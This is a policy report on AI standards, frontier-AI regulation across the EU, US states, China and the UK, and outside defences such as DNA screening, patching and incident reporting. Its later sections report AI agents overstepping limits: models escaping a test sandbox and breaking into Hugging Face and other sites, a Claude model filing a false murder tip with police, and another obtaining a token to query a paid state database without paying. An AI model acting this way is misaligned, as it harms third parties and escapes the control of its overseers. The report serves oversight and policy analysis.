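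The July 2026 amendment moved the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Late standards were one official reason, and Recital 40, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, also lists late guidance and countries' delays in setting up their authorities. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties only once the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Fixed dates are safer, because under the Commission's original proposal companies with experts on the standards committee could have delayed their own duties by objecting to drafts.

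The postponement may not be long enough. The original timetable gave companies about 15 months between the delivery of the standards and the start of the duties. If CEN and CENELEC published all the remaining standards on the last day of 2026, companies would have 11 months. By late October only EN 18286 was finished, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a European Parliament research briefing. The draft on risk management was still in progress. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

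The first standard to appear covers a process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. A process standard probably came first because these requirements depend little on what the latest model can do, unlike a standard for testing that model.

Standards for frontier models are even further behind. Marcelin reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation. At that pace, a request made in January 2027 would give developers their first harmonised standard for these models in June 2030.

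Until a harmonised standard is available, the AI Act lets developers use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the code in under a year, with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups. Following it does not create a presumption of compliance, although the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. A developer that does everything in the code may therefore still have to show that it complies with the Act. The code also leaves developers to choose many of their own tests, so an auditor can check that a company tested its model but has less basis for judging whether the tests were good.

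### Whether to write standards before the science settles

Some people want to delay setting standards because they fear locking in a weak method. Suppose a committee had started developing a standard test for dangerous biological knowledge in early 2024. A written exam would have been the obvious choice. Long before a three-year process could finish, models were beating experts on such exams, yet they gave no reliable help to the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial. An auditor using the new standard would have reported the same alarming result for every leading model and learned nothing about which was more dangerous.

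The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. These criteria are hard to meet in frontier evaluations because the results depend heavily on the setup.

Early standards may also favour the people who write them, because large companies can pay engineers to attend years of meetings, while small firms and charities often can't. Drafting standards is partly political, too. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the drafters have to make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights.

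The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the development of EU standards for AI. The Commission replied that, in a questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because "independents" could include consultants to technology companies and a headcount does not measure who writes the text. The Commission also admitted that it has no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

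Supporters of early standards can reply that waiting favours the big developers even more. Large companies may have too much influence over a committee's draft, but a developer has complete control over its own safety framework, which auditors usually have to use when there is no standard. Even a poor standard lets outsiders compare companies and gives critics a specific document to challenge.

Both sides are partly right, because they tend to have different kinds of standard in mind. The case for waiting is strong for test methods and pass marks, which go out of date as models improve, but much weaker for record-keeping. Without prescribing the test, a standard could require every test report to give the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the testers' hours and the computing budget. This would have been as useful in 2023 as it is now, because it lets readers judge how hard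 the testers tried.

### Guidance that changes every few months

For the tests themselves, a middle course is technical guidance that can be revised quickly, such as the Frontier Model Forum and AISI already publish. FAR.AI's list of known attacks, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, would suit this approach. FAR.AI could add a new attack within weeks of its discovery, whereas a formal committee might still be discussing the addition a year later.

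Issuing guidance quickly has drawbacks. The Forum is an industry body, so it may recommend only what its members already do. AISI has no commercial stake, but it depends on developers' cooperation for much of its access. Neither has to consult the public or answer every objection, and developers can ignore guidance from either. Frequent changes to the guidance also make it harder to compare audits from different years, although auditors can reduce this problem by naming the version they used and repeating a few of the old tests.

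Guidance would carry more weight if regulators recognised it. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions, and let companies use interim results of standards work to support claims of compliance. It would also clarify when the Commission may write its own "common specifications" as a back-up. The AI Act already allows these for high-risk systems, but in February the Commission said it was not planning any.

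The proposal is not yet law, and official recognition would delay the guidance somewhat. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. A similar three-month check would be tolerable for a list of attacks if companies had to defend against new ones in the meantime. If they could wait for the official version, attackers could use the list for three months before companies had to act on it.

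## Regulation: what the rules cover and whether they can be enforced

Companies can ignore a list of known attacks unless a law requires them to defend against those attacks. To compare such laws, it helps to ask which models and uses they cover, what they require beyond disclosure, who verifies that companies comply, what penalties a breach carries, and how quickly the rules can change.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) reproduces the text of California's law. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the EU's powers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the California and EU rules with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. China has binding rules of a different kind, and Britain has no law specific to frontier AI.

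| Question | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much like California, for models with a link to New York | Generative AI services for the mainland public | No specific law |
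| Beyond disclosure | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Follow the company's own framework | The same, and register with the state | Pass a security assessment before launch | Nothing specific |
| Who verifies | The AI Office | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | The internet regulator | AISI, if the developer agrees |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Depends on other laws; officials can also suspend a service | None specific |
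| Who can change the rules | The Commission for some thresholds, lawmakers for the rest | The Legislature | The legislature | The regulator, for its own measures | Parliament would have to pass a first law |

### The EU has strong powers and few people

Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice explains how in more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

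Christoph reports that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to ask other providers for more information. But the Code lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so the weaknesses of company safety frameworks carry over into the strictest of these regimes. The AI Office can still challenge a company's choices because it enforces the Act.

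The Office can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. Finally, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding.

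All the steps publicly known by late November 2026 belonged to the first stage. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received the initial requests for information, and Mätzler reports that providers of the most capable models got extra questions about systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

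In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said in September that the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

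Staffing may limit how far the Office can go. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If all 72 worked only on supervising 30 companies, each company would have between two and three officials on average. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget, while the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In June, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel adds expertise but not full-time investigators, and most of its members work at universities.

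Enforcement is also likely to be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened against a model provider in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. A large fine would probably also cause a dispute with the US government. After the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

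### California and New York enforce companies' own promises

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

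The framework must address ten subjects, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for most of them. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but does not have to hire any. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 improves on the Seoul commitments by giving legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since the state cannot fine them for breaking commitments they never made. Companies had other reasons to promise less even before the law, as xAI made its framework vaguer in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed it.

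In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group said in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Because SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, an investigator would have had to establish what OpenAI meant by the framework's wording before deciding whether the company had broken the law.

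SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Careful drafting gives a company less protection against this ban. A company that claims to have run a test it never ran would violate it, however vague its framework was. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Nobody routinely checks whether developers comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. A state official told the hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion had not met the law's threshold for a report.

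Outsiders' knowledge of that intrusion depended heavily on OpenAI's consent. The company let METR and Redwood Research investigate only for the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

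Employees can partly make up for the lack of audits by reporting problems. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Kwon and Casper found the New York law nearly identical to California's, but without whistleblower provisions. Unlike California's, it requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so officials will at least have a list of the companies they supervise. Neither law gives officials a way to verify what companies report, whereas Illinois requires audits.

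California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions. Only the Legislature can change them, so the state would probably need months to change which companies must have a framework, even though a company can revise its own framework in a day.

### Washington has bills, a task force and an old export law

In September 2026, Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Much of the federal effort has gone into stopping states from passing their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration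 considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Trump's statements on AI in autumn 2026 were inconsistent and created no legal duties for developers. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

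Several bills would create such duties. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one on 24 September that would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Its prospects may have improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, but Trump could still veto it.

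The administration's most forceful intervention required no new law. In June the Commerce Department, probably using export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and two frontier models went offline within hours. No other regulatory regime has acted as fast. But developers cannot plan for such orders because nobody has published what triggers them, and customers cannot tell whether officials acted because a model was dangerous or for some other reason.

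### China checks content and Britain tests by consent

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Officials can stop a product before the public uses it, which the EU and California do not routinely do. They can also write rules quickly. The regulator published the draft measures in April 2023, four months before they took effect.

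Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. A 2024 technical document, for example, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The refusal rate provides little evidence of whether the model could break out of a test environment. The measures also would not have covered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, because they exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance rather than law.

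Britain has some of the best government testers of AI models but no power to make developers cooperate with them. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, enforce their own laws when companies use AI, but none is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model is safe to release.

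### Models that stay inside the company

Product laws usually apply when a company sells something. A developer may use a frontier model internally for months before selling it, often with fewer safeguards and more access than customers get. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal model that can change the company's software and launch training runs.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers internal models. The Act's duties apply to models that a provider has placed on the EU market. One of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act defines "putting into service" to include a provider's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act probably covers most internal models that do real work. The law firm Weil reads the same recital more narrowly and considers a purely internal model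 generally outside the Act unless it is essential for providing a product or service or affects people's rights.

Another provision exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. According to Constantin, some lawyers think this exempts the summer's incidents, because they began in tests. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. She notes OpenAI's finding that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role at Hugging Face. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) identifies four ways of reading the Act to include internal use, and several objections.

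The testing exemption is a good defence if a company has only tested its model, but much weaker if the model was already writing the company's software. To determine how the model was used, a court would need records that only the company has. The Office would start with little information, because the Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the provider places it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

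The two state laws avoid part of this dispute by explicitly covering internal use. Developers must consider catastrophic risk before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, although California lets them propose another reasonable schedule. At METR's current doubling time, models' time horizons grow by almost 80% between quarterly summaries. The summaries don't have to include the test data, so officials cannot check the company's conclusions.

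A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and they would have few clues if the developer keeps a model internal. The bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing models that do not comply, which would not deter a company that has no plans to release its model.

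### Open weights and foreign developers

SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. If a company with $400 million in revenue published the weights of a frontier model, it would have to disclose basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework or a published risk assessment. California's legislators wrote in the law that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may be necessary.

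The EU exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk (Arnold & Porter, *Generally Speaking*, 2025). Basing the exemption on the model is better than basing it on the company's size. But an order to withdraw a model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

The rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. California could sue a Chinese company that published a dangerous model, but might never collect the fine if the company had no assets in the United States. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. American developers can try to avoid the EU's AI Act by excluding European use in their contracts, as Weil advises.

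A contract does not stop an AI agent from acting in another country. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. The EU is seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but Uuk's account of these efforts includes no agreement so far.

### What a $1 million fine means to a large developer

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion commits one violation of SB 53 and receives the maximum fine:

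$1,000,000 ÷ $50,000,000,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002%

The company would earn that amount in about ten and a half minutes. The fine is roughly the price of one level 2 audit, so a company that thought only about fines would skip any safeguard that cost more than the fine.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine in dollars | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
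| Schatz and Warner's bill, one violation lasting a year | $91 million | 0.18% |
| EU AI Act, any breach by a model provider, including withholding information | $1.5 billion | 3% |

A single failure could involve several violations, and SB 53 does not specify how to count them. Even 100 maximum fines would total only 0.2% of the company's revenue. The chance of getting caught also matters, and it is low where nobody inspects.

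Losing a market may be a stronger deterrent than a fine. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from the EU and all of that EU revenue depended on one model, withdrawing the model would cost about $34 million a day. After 44 days the loss would exceed the EU's maximum fine. The Commission would be reluctant to order a withdrawal, however, because European hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would lose it too.

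Lawsuits under older laws can also be more threatening than SB 53. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-ins. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A court that finds a public nuisance can order a company to stop the harmful activity or pay to repair the damage, and SB 53's cap does not limit the cost. A lawsuit also lets the state demand internal documents, which may worry executives more than SB 53's fine.

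### The case against more regulation

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Opponents argued that it was premature, and eight Californian members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Since the summer of 2026, that word no longer describes loss of control well. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

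It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which an annual audit could easily have missed. An auditor would have been more likely to notice weak monitoring of the tests, and that might have shortened the incident.

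Newsom himself objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He had a point, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models above a threshold of computing power. His objection is therefore a reason to update the threshold regularly rather than to have no law.

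Critics also say that compliance costs protect the companies already ahead. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 10% at one that earns $10 million. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with this criticism. However, the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists several trade associations that opposed it or wanted it amended, including TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which have had some of the largest technology companies among their members or backers. Those companies would have had little reason to object if they had expected the law to shield them from competition. Exempting small developers keeps their costs down but leaves a gap in SB 53 for open-weight models.

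Competition with China is a weak argument against disclosure rules and audits, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. China also imposes its own checks before launch. The argument is stronger against rules that delay a model. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. A compulsory two-month delay could erase 29% to 50% of that lead if Chinese developers kept working. The loss would be smaller if the delay applied only to public release and defenders could use the model in the meantime.

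Finally, existing law applies to AI, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. It can cover harms that legislators failed to foresee when writing a new law, and courts can adapt it without waiting for a legislature. But it mostly takes effect after the damage is done, and it can be very slow. In 2000, local governments in California began suing lead paint makers for creating a public nuisance, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

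Enforcing existing law also depends on evidence that developers hold. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By November the office was accusing the company of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If developers had to keep records of their internal tests and let inspectors see them, prosecutors could use existing laws sooner and with better evidence.

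## Defences outside AI companies: screening, patching, incident reporting and crisis plans

People outside the AI companies can often stop an attack before it does damage, even after a model has helped to plan it, because attackers need things that a model cannot supply. Someone making a virus needs DNA, for example, and a fraudster needs a bank to move the money. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, so they also protect against the misuse of open-weight models whose users have removed the safeguards.

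### Screening DNA orders and stopping payments

Laboratories buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that puts its share of the market at about 80%, have promised to do both checks. An attacker can try the other suppliers, just as someone refused by Claude can try Grok.

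Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require suppliers to screen. The European Commission proposed similar requirements in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary.

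Compulsory screening would still have to be effective. In an FBI-approved test, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Turning the fragments into a live virus takes skills that most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked. But an attacker can also evade screening by splitting an order between suppliers so that none sees the whole, and suppliers can catch this only if they share records.

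AI also makes it easier to disguise an order. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI design tools to rewrite 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins into more than 70,000 variants. Some screening programs missed many of these variants, but after the makers updated the programs, they caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would be harmful. The study is encouraging mainly because the makers fixed most of the weakness before publication.

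Banks have a similar chance to intervene. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with fake versions of his colleagues and sent about $25 million to fraudsters in 15 transfers. A bank can notice 15 large payments to unfamiliar accounts without knowing that the video call was fake. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 each, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. They can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. The reimbursement rule gives both banks a financial reason to check payments, whereas most DNA suppliers have no such reason to check orders.

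### The gap between finding a flaw and fixing it

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the maker writes a fix and users install it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Installation can take almost as long. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches examined flaws that attackers were already using. Once fixes were available, 85% of these flaws were still open after 30 days, half after about 55 days and 8% after a year. Attackers began exploiting such flaws on a large scale after a median of five days.

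These figures make the adaptation buffer look short. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch. If the model had found a flaw on launch day and the software's maker had fixed it that same day, then at the patching pace Verizon reported, at least 85% of users would still have been exposed when the weights came out.

Delaying a patch is sometimes reasonable. A hospital cannot switch off a scanner in the middle of the working day, and the manufacturers of older equipment may no longer provide fixes. Updates can also do damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But waiting leaves systems open to attack. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts in England using a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.

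In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in AI-powered defence, as Otto (2026) reports in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. They described a narrow "defenders' window" before attacks become more sophisticated. Several of them sell the tools they recommend, but they are probably right about the window. AI can find flaws and draft fixes quickly, but the fixes are then delayed while people test and install them, and a small water company may have only one person to do this.

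**HAWK was easy to replace because nobody depended on it.** HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving 128-bit strength to 64 bits would cut an attacker's work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

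A signature scheme already in use could take years to replace. Researchers published a serious attack in 2005 on SHA-1, a function that many signature systems relied on, and the US standards institute NIST doesn't plan to retire it completely until the end of 2030. Every browser, payment terminal and car that checks signatures has to change. Some devices use signatures to verify their own updates, so once attackers can forge them, owners can no longer trust the update meant to fix the problem. This is a strong reason to have AI attack new schemes before anyone adopts them, since $100,000 is very little compared with the cost of a worldwide replacement.

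### What companies have to report, and how fast

If a defence fails, other people can protect themselves only if someone tells them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several deadlines for reporting incidents. EU law requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days.

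| Rules | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |
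| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

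Definitions of reportable incidents are narrow. California's rule on deception, for example, applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Narrow definitions spare officials thousands of trivial reports, but they also exclude near misses, which have been one of the best sources of warnings in aviation. The Hugging Face intrusion did not reach California's threshold.

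The White House announced a much broader duty on 9 October 2026. Its Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's term for advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the group called this "not optional" but gave no penalties or means of enforcement. The statement cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but no law.

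In the same month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) listed notifying the government as one of ten voluntary practices. Its definition of an incident is the most useful for catching problems early. It covers significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits, even if nobody is hurt. A company could therefore be required to report an incident according to the White House, be free not to according to the agencies, and have no duty to report it under California law.

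Developers also have only part of the information about an attack. The victim may not know that an AI agent caused the damage, while the developer may have the agent's logs without knowing about the damage. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, hospitals, energy suppliers and other important organisations must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident. In November the US task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information was close to expiring at the time.

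### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was following staff instructions to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page for submitting tips about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip, without a name or contact details, saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Staff had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not ruled out forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case.

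| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its own test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of the discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date of the notification. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

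Almost 90% of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. A reporting deadline cannot shorten that part, because it runs from when the company learns of the incident. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the remaining nine days to three, and California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened them. None of the rules in the table would have applied, because nobody was hurt. Anthropic took so long to learn of the incident because nobody there was promptly checking what this test did to real websites.

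The police didn't notice either. Their system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The filter prevented the harm, but it also removed the only likely way for anyone in Philadelphia to raise the alarm. A more convincing tip, with a name and a telephone number, might have got through and wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person.

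The false tip was one of several incidents. A State Department official told Axios that an Anthropic model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form. The department learned of them on 8 October, about five months after the first, and had processed none of them. Anthropic's report also describes a model that used a flaw in a university's server to run commands. Mythos 5 needed data that a state agency sold, so it obtained an access token from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying.

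Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were less severe than its cybersecurity incidents of the summer. This is plausible, but it covers only cases Anthropic found by searching its own records. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and built a tool to block such behaviour. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the tool stopped every case in the report. That test was easy to pass because the developers already knew those cases. A better test would use kinds of misbehaviour the developers had never seen.

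### Ministers for a day

Reports are useful only if the people who receive them know what to do next. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that tested this with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercises. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet facing a simulated crisis and had to agree on a response.

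In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so restricting the model meant admitting a mistake and hurting a national champion. But the cabinet could at least put pressure on the developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and no order to FlowGPT's developer could do anything about copies of the new model.

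The officials found several things missing:

- **Escalation thresholds.** Nobody had agreed in advance when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, so participants spent time debating what they were facing.
- **Independent technical capacity.** Without their own means of testing FlowGPT, they had to rely on its developer's assessment, which might have been biased.
- **Information from developers.** They knew only what the company chose to share. They suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more.
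- **A baseline of exposure.** National agencies had not assessed how vulnerable their critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide whom to help first.

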